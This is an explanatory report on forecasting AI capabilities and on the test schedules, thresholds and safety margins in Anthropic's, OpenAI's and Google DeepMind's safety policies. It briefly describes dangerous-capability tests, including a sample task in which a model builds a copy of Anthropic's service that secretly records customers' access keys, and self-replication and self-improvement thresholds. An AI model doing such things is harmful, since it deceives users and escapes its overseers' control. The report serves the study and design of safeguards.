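If a reserved chip costs $2 an hour and a short-term one $4, the company should reserve only enough chips to leave a 50% chance of needing more. Even with a perfect plan, it would then rent at the higher price about half the time, so Anthropic's short-term contracts do not prove that it planned badly. If short-term chips cost $8, the company should reserve enough to lower the chance of needing more to 25%.

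The rule works only if the company can always rent chips at short notice and can guess the price. Neither was safe to assume in 2026, when rents for older chips rose by more than half and then fell. When there are no chips to rent, a shortage costs the company whatever it loses by turning customers away, which may be much more than the rent.

### Claude Code: a product started before the model was ready

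Companies that build products on AI models can also design for the next model. Anthropic's Claude Code is a tool that writes and changes software from a programmer's description. Boris Cherny began building it in September 2024, when Anthropic's models could not yet write code well enough to make the tool worthwhile. In a podcast interview transcribed by Versolexis, he says Anthropic designs for the model it expects in six months, and he advises startup founders to do the same.

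Cherny's first version was a simple chat program in the terminal, the text window where programmers type commands. He then let the model run commands itself. When he asked what music he was listening to, it wrote a short script that looked up the song in his music player, which he had not expected it to be able to do.

Colleagues began using the prototype within days. They used it to manage versions of their code and run routine commands, and later to write tests, which was less risky than changing the product. Claude Code wrote only about 10% of Cherny's code when Anthropic released it in February 2025.

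Claude Opus 4 came out in May 2025, eight months after Cherny had started. It solved 72.5% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 49% for the model Anthropic had released the previous October, and it could work on one task for several hours. Anthropic took Claude Code out of preview the same day. Cherny says he stopped writing code by hand altogether with Opus 4.5, released that November, so a model that could write all his code took about 14 months to arrive. The six-month forecast was too optimistic, but this did little damage because people were already using the tool for smaller jobs.

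The team threw away most of what it built, and by early 2026 no part of the program was more than six months old. Cherny estimates that extra code to make up for a model's weaknesses might improve its results by 10% to 20%, until the next model makes that code unnecessary. He expected "plan mode", which makes the model propose a plan before it changes anything, to become unnecessary too. It took him half an hour to write and consists mostly of an instruction not to write code yet.

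Some of his forecasts were wrong. He kept the text window because he thought any more elaborate design would be out of date within six months. A year earlier, he would have given the text window only three more months, but programmers were still using it at the time of the interview. He had also tried hiding some details of the model's work once it made fewer mistakes, but users complained, so he let them bring the details back.

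Cherny describes much of this history as an accident, so the six-month rule may partly be an after-the-fact explanation of a success. He also worked at the company that was training the next model, and its leaders had long been trying to make their models good at programming. A small company that depends on someone else's model has less reason to expect that the ability it needs will arrive on time.

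### Siri: a promise made before the model worked

Apple announced a similar product before it had a model that could do the job. In June 2024 it presented a new version of Siri, its voice assistant, that would search a user's messages and emails and take actions inside apps. For example, a user could ask when their mother's flight would land, and Siri would find the flight in an email and check its progress. Apple advertised these features with the iPhone 16 that autumn, but in March 2025 it postponed them and withdrew an advertisement.

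Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, later said that the company had a working version but that it was not reliable enough, so his engineers had to rebuild it on a different design. Requests like the one about the flight are hard to handle reliably. If Siri has to complete three steps and gets each right 90% of the time, it answers correctly only 73% of the time. To reach 95%, it would need to get each step right more than 98% of the time.

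Claude Code was unreliable at first too, but programmers could check its work and use it only where it helped. Someone who asks Siri about a flight usually wants to avoid looking it up, and may miss the arrival if the answer is wrong. So Apple could not release a version that worked most of the time and improve it later, as Anthropic had done. Apple had also announced a date, so it could no longer wait quietly for a better model, and people had already bought phones expecting the new Siri. In January 2026 Apple and Google announced that Google's Gemini models would help power the new Siri.

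## Forecasting what a future model will be able to do

In June 2024, Apple's engineers could have estimated fairly well what chips they would be able to buy two years later. But they needed to predict when a language model would get several steps in a row right almost every time, which was harder.

Compute is easier to predict because it depends mainly on spending, which companies raise in fairly regular steps. In *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI*, Filan recalls that Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later worked at OpenAI, wrote a story in 2021 in which the largest model of 2024 took 5 × 10^25 operations to train. Epoch AI later estimated the same figure for Google's Gemini Ultra. The match was partly luck, since Epoch thought its estimate could be wrong by a factor of five. But compute was growing about fourfold a year, so even an error that large would have meant the forecast was off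 by only 14 months.

A scaling law can turn a forecast of compute into a forecast of average error, but it can't show which tasks the model will be able to do. In a 50-step task, for example, raising a model's accuracy on each step from 95% to 99% raises its chance of finishing without a mistake from 8% to 61%. A model's abilities also depend on the tools people give it and on how developers train it after the main run, as OpenAI found when small reasoning models beat GPT-4.5 at mathematics. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, say that most of their uncertainty about the pace of AI comes from not knowing what abilities a given amount of compute will produce.

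### Extending a trend in test scores

The simplest method is to plot the best score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and extend the line. A straight line would eventually pass 100%, so forecasters often extend the logarithm of the odds instead:

ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the share of tasks the model gets right. If the best score rises from 20% to 50% in a year, this method predicts 80% a year later and 94% the year after that. A straight line through the scores would give 80% and then 110%.

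The method assumes that progress will continue at the same rate and that the test has no faulty questions, which would keep even a perfect model below 100%. It also needs several scores well above zero. A new test gives forecasters little data, as the Remote Labor Index shows. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025 to measure how often AI agents could complete real paid freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% at a high effort setting.

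The odds of success had risen 27-fold in 13 months, a trend nobody could have fitted to the first set of scores. Anthropic's comparison also put both its own Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about 21%. A forecast that the best agent would score 20% in November 2026 would therefore have looked excellent or badly wrong depending on whether one model was released by then.

Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has equal units, as the Celsius scale does, so going from 40% to 50% on a test may be a much larger or smaller improvement than going from 80% to 90%. This mostly affects claims that progress is speeding up or slowing down. A forecast that a model will reach a given score by a given date is still easy to check, but the planner has to know what that score means in practice.

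### METR's task-length measure

To avoid tests that models quickly outgrow, METR puts short and long tasks on one scale. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long a human expert takes on tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how its staff calculate the figure. They pay skilled programmers and security specialists to do most of the tasks, and average the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. Finally they fit a curve to its success rate, which can be written as

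p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the time a human needs, h is the 50% time horizon, and k controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is always shorter. With a 50% horizon of 40 hours, it is 10 hours if k is 1 and 5.5 hours if k is 0.7.

The horizon describes how difficult the tasks are for people, and the agent usually works several times faster than they do. Nearly all the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity. They come with full instructions and an automatic check of the result. METR compares a two-hour task to what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours, because someone who already knew the project would be quicker.

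In the years before 2025, the length of task that models could complete doubled about every seven months. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated a doubling time of about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for the first part of 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the measure in November 2026 with longer and more open-ended tasks, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the latest doubling time is about 3.6 months and that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

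To project the trend, a forecaster counts the doublings between the present horizon and the target horizon. Going from 40 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours takes 5.6 doublings. That is 20 months at the latest rate, or 40 months at the old rate of seven months per doubling.

The present horizon is quite uncertain, and David Rein of METR has called the measurement "extremely noisy" (quoted in the newsletter Understanding AI). METR (2026) warned that its choice of tasks alone could often make its estimate wrong by a factor of two in either direction, and that fitting other reasonable curves would lower the 50% horizon of recent models by up to 35%. METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval of about 5 to 66 hours. The interval was this wide because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks available.

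A systematic error in the human task times has a limited effect on a long-range forecast. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that such an error could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 shifts the forecast date by only about four months. The doubling time itself could change if METR gave its harder tasks to better programmers, a possible bias that remains untested.

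Multiplying task length by the same factor may not always increase difficulty for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This weakens forecasts based on the older part of the trend, but it does not explain the fast growth since mid-2025, when the best models' horizons were already well past 30 minutes.

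### Asking people, and writing scenarios

One way to forecast an ability is to ask AI researchers when they expect it to arrive, on the assumption that people who build AI models can also foresee where the field is going. Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, describes surveys in which Grace and colleagues asked thousands of researchers in 2022 and 2023 when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The expected wait fell by about 30% in a single year, and individual answers varied widely. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the average predicted wait for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as a person at everything, fell from about 50 years to about 5 years over a five-year period.

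In forecasting tournaments, forecasters answer narrower questions and have their answers scored. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If the event happens, a 10% forecast scores 0.81 and a 50% forecast scores 0.25. Tournaments reward careful probabilities, but the organisers have to choose questions years before anyone knows which ones will matter.

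A detailed scenario describes one possible future month by month. The best known is *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, an invented company called OpenBrain concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research. In 2027 its models take over all its programming and then improve one another until they far exceed human ability. A scenario can show how events might affect each other, which a trend line cannot. But each added detail makes the whole scenario less likely to come true exactly. Kokotajlo and his colleagues meant *AI 2027* as an illustration, and his median date was already later than 2027 when they published it.

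### How the forecasts turned out

Two forecasting tournaments included questions about how well AI would do at mathematics. In August 2021 the forecasting company Hypermind ran one for Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at Berkeley. Entrants forecast the best score an AI would get on MATH, a test of secondary-school competition problems. The record was then about 7%. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with outstanding records in earlier contests) when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

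The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted in January 2026 how far METR's measure would rise that year, and reviewed the forecast in March. The table compares these forecasts with several others, including some from *AI 2027* and a separate survey about progress in 2025.

| Forecaster and date | Prediction | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, 2021 | Largest model of 2024 takes 5 × 10^25 operations | About the same | None visible |
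| Hypermind contestants, August 2021 | 12.7% on MATH by June 2022 | 50.3% | Too slow |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Olympiad gold in 2035 | July 2025 | Too slow |
| AI experts, 2022 | Olympiad gold in 2030 | July 2025 | Too slow |
| AI 2025 survey | 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025 | 81% | Too fast |
| AI 2025 survey | Combined revenue of leading AI companies in 2025 | About twice the forecast | Too slow |
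| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Too fast |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | OpenAI's annualised revenue reaches $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly too slow |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | A company worth $500 billion in June 2025 | October 2025 | Too fast |
| Fast case for 2025 | 8-hour horizon by August 2025 | About 2.3 hours | Too fast |
| Cotra, January 2026 | 24-hour horizon by the end of 2026 | About 40 hours by November | Too slow |

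ryan_greenblatt had found the "fast case" fairly plausible but never offered it as a best guess. Cotra's comparison is loose because METR changed its tasks during the year.

Forecasters have mostly underestimated progress in mathematics. The Hypermind contestants expected a score of 52% on MATH in 2025, but a model came within two points of that three years early. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of Olympiad gold by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached gold in time, so their Brier scores on that question would be 0.95 and 0.84, both far worse than the 0.25 for a 50% forecast. Developers can check mathematical answers automatically and reward models for getting them right, so models' mathematical ability was unusually easy to improve once developers started training them this way.

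Programming answers are often easy to check too, but forecasts of programming progress were too fast for 2025, perhaps because some forecasters expected a sudden jump from the new training methods. They were then too slow for 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes one of the slow forecasts. When Cotra made it, the best model had a time horizon of five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She predicted 24 hours to allow for faster growth, with a range from 15 to 40 (her 20th and 80th percentiles). Within weeks, METR measured about 12 hours for a new model.

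Most of that error came from the assumed doubling time. A five-hour horizon in late November 2025 would grow to 18 hours in thirteen months if it doubled every seven months, and to 48 hours if it doubled every four. Cotra had seen signs of the faster rate but gave them only a little weight.

Revenue forecasts were too low in both sources, although *AI 2027* came close. Forecasts of how much AI would speed up programmers were too high at first. In a randomised trial by METR, experienced open-source developers took longer to complete tasks with early-2025 AI tools than without AI. There are too few forecasts here to support a rule for each field, except perhaps that forecasters should allow for earlier dates when success is easy to check automatically.

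### How the authors of AI 2027 graded themselves

In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo compared their scenario with what happened in 2025. They gave each numerical prediction a pace, where 100% means progress on schedule and 50% means progress half as fast. The overall pace was about 65%. At that pace, the leap from automated programming to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029 instead of within 2027. By July, with more data, they thought the pace was more like 75%.

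The 65% is an average over categories rather than individual predictions, because seven of the 15 predictions were about compute, where the scenario had done well. Averaging over individual predictions gives 75%, and the median prediction was at 84%. METR's measure was at 66% of the pace in the published graph, but that graph contained an error. Against a corrected central projection, it was at 104%.

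Most of the descriptive predictions were also accurate. Coding agents became useful, and agents for everyday errands struggled to find users. But the scenario had its leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, while the authors estimated the real lead among American companies at zero to two months.

They have revised their dates several times since. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is reached when a company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. One reason for the change was that Kokotajlo now thought an automated coder would need an 80% horizon of one year instead of three. If the horizon doubles every four months, that revision alone brings the date forward by more than six months.

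In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added other methods to their forecast because they saw "huge weaknesses" in the time horizon (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). Nobody knows how long a horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any horizon would be enough. They preferred to extrapolate how much AI was speeding up programmers at AI companies, but their forecast dates barely changed.

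In November METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI itself. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was therefore speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario. Their August models had given such a speedup at most a 4% chance. The forecasters all now thought that a "superhuman AI researcher", good enough for a company to dismiss its human researchers, would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development.

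On this measure, the scenario had gone from too fast to too slow in nine months. But the revision relies heavily on one estimate for one company, and METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times. Lifland and colleagues also published quickly and warned of possible errors. Their methods gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028, and that range is probably a better guide to their uncertainty than any single median.

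### Test results and useful work

Critics object that a model can do very well on benchmarks and still be much less useful at work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how people share the graph to suggest that AI will soon replace many office workers, although the tasks behind it are tidier than most jobs. METR agrees that the tasks are tidier, and in its follow-up research, agents did substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when a program checked it.

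Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used Epoch AI's combined benchmark index to estimate the length of task a model should complete 80% of the time on METR's measure. These estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figures for its own research work and 41 times as long as Google's. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard expected of an employee. METR reported in its November update that it had asked models to design new evaluations and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

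Defenders of the measure can reply that a constant gap only delays the date. A factor of 33 is five doublings, or about 18 months at the latest rate. METR also found similar exponential growth in other fields, although the horizons themselves were very different. Models are also getting better at real work. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its agents completed 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The best score on the Remote Labor Index, which also uses real projects, rose much faster.

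The reply fails if the gap keeps growing, as Naam says it did between June and October. But that is only four months, and companies may give their agents harder work as they improve, which would hide some of the progress. For now, a planner should treat benchmark trends as good evidence about work that software can check and weak evidence about work that needs judgement. Misuse that requires only steps that software can check could therefore become possible well before AI is dependable at work that needs judgement.

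### Which forecasts get checked

A second objection is that the forecasts with known results are a selected sample. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, points out that most year-ahead predictions about AI are never checked. As with Kurzweil's predictions, people remember the striking cases and forget thousands of vague ones. Questions with clear answers also tend to be about benchmarks, so the record contains little about trust, habits or how organisations change.

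The best way to avoid choosing forecasts after the event is to publish a full list in advance and grade all of it. The State of AI Report does this with about ten predictions a year. Of the 69 it had graded from 2018 to 2025, 33 were right, 13 were partly right and 23 were wrong. However, the same people write the predictions and grade them. The 48% hit rate also means little unless we know how likely the events seemed beforehand. It would be impressive for events that seemed to have a 10% chance and poor for events that seemed almost certain.

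Selection is a smaller problem for the mathematics forecasts, since the organisers had fixed the questions years earlier and outsiders decided the results. But both tournaments took place just before a period of very fast progress. If AI had stalled in 2022, the forecasters' caution would have looked right, so their errors do not prove that forecasters will underestimate progress in the next five years.

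### Stating a forecast so that a planner can use it

A single date leaves out most of what a forecaster believes. Ord cites Kokotajlo's forecast, as it stood earlier in 2026, for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo considered 2028 the most likely year, but gave only a 27% chance of reaching the milestone by then. The median was 2030, and the 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord's own interval, for a somewhat different milestone, was 3 to 100 years.

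A planner can get a more useful range by asking about one ability. Suppose a company wants to sell a tool that needs a model to complete month-long programming tasks, about 160 hours of human work, 80% of the time. If today's 80% horizon is between 5 and 10 hours, it has to double four or five times, which takes one to three years at three to seven months per doubling. But if real work lags behind the benchmark by the factor of 33 that Naam found at OpenAI, the horizon has to double another five times, and the whole process takes roughly two to six years.

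These ranges come from combining assumptions, so the forecaster has to assign probabilities to them. In November 2026 the company might estimate a 10% chance by the end of 2027, 50% by the end of 2029 and 90% by the end of 2033. It should also name the test that will settle the question, such as 20 of its own past projects that no model has seen, and say whether the forecast assumes developers will not deliberately slow down.

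The earliest dates need the most care when the forecast is for a safeguard. In the invented example of the chemistry filter, the company could accept only a 1 in 300 chance of the model arriving before the filter, so it could not work out when to start from a forecast that stops at the 10% date. It also can't trust a very small probability just because a forecasting model produced it. The AI Futures Project's August models gave less than a 4% chance to an outcome that seems to have happened within three months.

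The company should state in advance what evidence would change its forecast. For the programming tool, the predicted dates would become earlier if the success rate on the company's own projects doubled within six months, and later if benchmark scores kept rising but the success rate did not.

Some evidence takes longer to become clear. A horizon of 40 hours now will grow to about 127 hours in six months if it doubles every 3.6 months, and to about 72 hours if it doubles every seven. When each measurement can be wrong by a factor of two, those results are hard to tell apart. After a year they would be about 400 and 130 hours, which are much easier to distinguish.

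A company might therefore review the doubling time once a year and its own tests every three months, as often as the AI Futures Project aims to update its forecasts. It should do so sooner if a major new model comes out. Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026 needed revising by early March.

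## Setting capability thresholds, safety margins and test intervals

A company that cannot predict when a model will become dangerous can tie its safeguards to an ability instead of a date. For example, it might promise to have a chemistry filter working before it releases any model that can guide a beginner through making a chemical weapon. The promise still applies if models gain that ability two years earlier than expected.

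The company still needs a forecast, because a filter takes months to build and it has to know the ability is close before a model has it. A frontier safety framework therefore sets a capability threshold, a warning point below it, and a schedule of tests to detect when a model reaches the warning point. The gap between the warning point and the threshold, and the time between tests, should depend on how fast models improve. If progress is much faster than the company expected, a model can pass both points between two tests.

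### Compute, calendar or measured ability

One option is to apply stricter rules to any model trained with more than a certain number of operations. A developer knows the total roughly before training begins, and an outsider can estimate it from the number of chips. But the total is a poor guide to what the model can do, because it doesn't account for better algorithms and data.

Testing at fixed calendar intervals catches some improvements that compute-based intervals miss. For example, a company may give the same model better tools and instructions between January and June, and a test every few months will pick up the difference. However, when progress speeds up, more of it happens between tests.

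Testing a model's abilities directly gives the closest measure of the danger, but good tests are slow and expensive, and they need a model that is at least partly trained. Testers can also miss an ability because they did not prompt the model in the right way.

Companies have mostly used compute and time to decide when to test, and the test results to decide which safeguards a model needs. Nine of the twelve company policies that METR compared specify how often to test.

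### Anthropic's 2023 policy

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), based loosely on the levels laboratories use for dangerous germs. The company placed Claude 2, its best model at the time, at ASL-2. ASL-2 models show early signs of dangerous abilities but are too unreliable to be much use to an attacker.

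A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. It would also count if it could do these things after further training that cost less than 1% of the original run. Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic had to be able to protect its weights from criminals and other hackers without government backing. It could release the model only if experts had tried and failed to get seriously dangerous help from it.

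Anthropic promised to test for these abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during a training run, and every three months to catch improvements made after training. It designed the tests to give warning before a model became dangerous, and aimed for a sixfold safety margin in effective compute. The margin was larger than the fourfold interval so that training could continue during the tests.

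In the worst case, a model falls just short of the warning point in one test, and the next test comes after a fourfold increase in effective compute. Effective compute can then grow only by a factor of 6/4, or 1.5, before the danger begins. The time this gives the company depends on the training run. Suppose a 100-day run steadily uses ten times the effective compute of the previous model. It reaches four times the old total on day 40 and six times on day 60, so the company has 20 days to finish testing and decide whether to stop.

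If a test showed warning signs before the protections for the next level were ready, Anthropic had to pause training and study the model. If the tests had been too cautious, it could write better ones and then resume. If the model was close to the next level, training had to wait for the protections. If the model had already passed the threshold, the company had to lock down access to the weights at once, and senior staff would consider deleting them.

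The policy included five sample tasks for testing whether a model could act on its own, each of which would take a human expert two to eight hours. In one, the model had to build a working copy of Anthropic's service that secretly recorded customers' access keys. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts, because Anthropic expected developers could easily improve a 10% success rate. Passing half the tasks counted as a warning.

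Even with these lenient rules, a test this small could miss a dangerous model. A model that succeeds on 10% of its attempts at every task has a 65% chance of passing each one (1 − 0.9^10). It has about a 77% chance of passing at least three of the five, so the test would miss it nearly a quarter of the time. Anthropic chose the 50% pass mark to create the safety margin, but gave no calculation showing that it corresponded to a factor of six in effective compute.

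### What Anthropic found after a year

In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed how well it had kept to the policy. Its latest round of tests had finished three days late. Some tests left out basic techniques for improving a model's performance, such as letting it reason step by step or make several attempts and keep the best. In one domain, which the company did not name, staff had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold margin. Anthropic said that nobody could confidently predict such a margin with current techniques, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions.

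The three-day delay was trivial, because effective compute grows by only about 2% in that time even if it grows 13-fold a year. The missing margin was more serious, because the whole schedule depended on it. Anthropic judged the risk minimal for the time being because abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but acknowledged that it might need numerical predictions later.

The new policy kept the fourfold trigger but replaced the three-month interval with six months of accumulated post-training improvements. Anthropic explained that testing every three months had forced its teams to prioritize frequency over thorough tests and better methods. It also dropped the sixfold margin because the science of testing was not mature enough to determine how large the margin should be.

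Testing every six months instead of every three can give a company earlier warning, but only if the extra time makes the tests better. When effective compute grows 13-fold a year, it rises by a factor of 1.9 in three months. If hurried tests underestimate a model by more than that, good tests every six months give earlier warning than hurried tests every three. Anthropic informally estimated that improvements made after training were worth a factor of three a year, so tests that leave out several of them could easily be wrong by a factor of two. However, Anthropic could have kept a simple test every three months alongside a thorough one every six.

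Anthropic now had to make a convincing case that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold, instead of using the numerical margin. If it could not, it had to treat the model as having passed the threshold, as it did in May 2025 when it first applied the ASL-3 protections. This rule leads to more protection when test results are uncertain, but it becomes difficult to use if the uncertainty is permanent. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that it was increasingly hard to rule out that a model had reached the next threshold for AI research, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like. The company rewrote the whole policy later that month.

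### How long a sixfold margin lasts

A company that needs time to finish its safeguards has to convert a margin in effective compute into months. If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, a margin of m lasts

12 · ln(m) / ln(g) months

To estimate g, a planner can start with raw training compute, which Epoch AI estimates has grown about 4.2-fold a year (3.7 to 4.6). Emberson and Edelman used a further threefold a year for better algorithms, and multiplying the two gives about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a sixfold margin lasts 8.4 months.

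In the worst case, a model passes the warning point just after a test, and the company does not find out until the next test, a full interval later. The table shows how much time is then left to finish the safeguards. It illustrates the arithmetic and does not describe any company's actual schedule, since Anthropic dropped the sixfold margin when it adopted the six-month interval.

| Growth in effective compute per year | Sixfold margin lasts | Time left, tests every 3 months | Time left, tests every 6 months |
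|---|---|---|---|
| 13-fold | 8.4 months | 5.4 months | 2.4 months |
| 30-fold | 6.3 months | 3.3 months | about 10 days |
| 35-fold | 6.0 months | 3.0 months | 1 to 2 days |
| 42-fold | 5.8 months | 2.8 months | none |

The 35-fold row uses Anthropic's rough estimate of average growth from 2018 to 2024, which combines compute, algorithms and improvements made after training. The 42-fold row replaces the threefold figure for algorithms with Anson Ho's best guess of tenfold. At these rates, testing every six months leaves almost no time or fails.

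Testing after every fourfold increase helps when growth is fast. At 30-fold annual growth, the test comes after 4.9 months and leaves about six weeks instead of ten days. But Anthropic's 2024 policy set a target of about a month for testing and the decision that follows, which would use up most of those six weeks.

Growth may also speed up. If progress went twice as fast as the 13-fold rate, as METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests it might, the margin would last 4.2 months, and a company testing every three months would have about five weeks left when it next tested. A margin that was adequate when a company wrote its policy can therefore later become too small.

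It is safer to start from the safeguard's lead time and work backwards. If L is that lead time, i is the test interval and e is the time the tests take, all in months, the company needs a margin of

m = g^((i + e + L)/12)

Suppose a safeguard takes eight months to build, about as long as Anthropic's automated search for jailbreaks took. With tests every three months that take a month to run, the exponent is 1, so the margin has to equal a full year's growth. That is a factor of 13 at the lower rate or 35 at Anthropic's estimate, both much more than six.

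A margin this wide would trigger many early warnings, and how disruptive they are depends on what the company must do in response. Anthropic's 2023 rules required it to pause training if a warning came before protections were in place, and the pause could have lasted most of a year. A warning that only requires the company to start building a safeguard is much less disruptive. A company could therefore use two warning points, an early one for starting work on the safeguard and a later one for stopping the training run.

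### Why effective compute can miss a dangerous ability

All of this assumes that a dangerous ability grows in step with effective compute. Anthropic planned to measure effective compute from a model's performance, such as its average error on a test set. By 2024 it intended to use a weighted mix of datasets on relevant subjects such as programming and science, but called the method an open research question.

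An average can hide a large change in one subject. Suppose chemistry makes up 1% of the test set, and a developer adds better chemistry texts to the training data that cut the chemistry error by a tenth. The overall error falls by only 0.1%. Under the scaling law used earlier for the 1.8-trillion-weight model, roughly a quarter more compute would produce the same drop, far less than the fourfold increase that triggers a test. The model could therefore become much more useful to someone making a chemical weapon without being tested.

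Further training after the main run, better tools and better instructions cause a similar problem. Anthropic used calendar time to schedule tests for these improvements because it had no measure of their effect. A three- or six-month interval at least ensures that the model is tested regularly, but it doesn't measure how much the model changed between tests.

Effective compute is still useful for deciding when to test, because a fourfold increase is a good reason to expect some new abilities. But it is a poor unit for a safety margin, since nobody has shown that a factor of six corresponds to any particular distance from being able to help with a weapon. A better margin would measure the ability itself. For instance, if a company considers it dangerous for beginners using the model to complete two-thirds of the steps in a harmless substitute for the dangerous task, it might act when they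 complete a third. It would still have to forecast how quickly models will get from a third to two-thirds.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI (2023) planned to test its models whenever effective compute more than doubled or researchers made a major algorithmic breakthrough. It also planned to forecast risks so that safety and security teams had enough time to prepare. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) puts more weight on describing dangerous abilities. OpenAI tracks three kinds, each with two thresholds.

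| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole process without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
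| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Improves AI without human researchers |

OpenAI requires strong security while it develops a model at the High level. In biology and cybersecurity, it also requires safeguards against misuse before it releases the model externally. A Critical model needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never intends to release it. In 2025 the company had not decided what those safeguards would be, and it committed to halting further development until it had. Astra reached the Critical level in cybersecurity in 2026.

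OpenAI had some reason to leave the Critical safeguards unspecified in 2025, because it would have had to guess what they should look like. But this also meant that defining them would become urgent just when a model was close to the threshold. The High level in self-improvement partly addresses this problem, because OpenAI treats it as the point by which it must have made significant progress on the safety research and security that a Critical model will need.

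The threshold for Critical self-improvement can also give warning too late. A model reaches it if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it speeds up progress so much that, for several months in a row, a new generation takes a fifth as long as it did in 2024. Three months at that speed produce as much progress as 15 months at the 2024 rate. If effective compute had been growing 13-fold a year before the speed-up, a sixfold margin would run out after about seven weeks. A company should therefore rely on signs that a model is a superhuman research scientist, and treat the sustained speed-up as confirmation.

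OpenAI also allows for tests that miss some of a model's capabilities. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European law, treats the result of a single round of testing as a lower limit on what a model can do. OpenAI says it has sometimes treated a model as past a threshold because it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. This works like a safety margin, though its size depends on the reviewers' judgement.

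### Google DeepMind's warning tests

In its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024), Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of further training. It planned to design "early warning evaluations" that would leave an adequate safety margin, but did not quantify that margin. If effective compute grows 13-fold a year, a sixfold increase takes 8.4 months, so the three-month tests would usually have come first.

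The current version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), sets no fixed interval between tests, in either compute or time. Google DeepMind tests a new frontier model before its first outside release. It tests a later version if the model has improved enough to undermine the earlier case for release. Between these full assessments, staff check new versions with general benchmarks and sometimes shorter warning tests.

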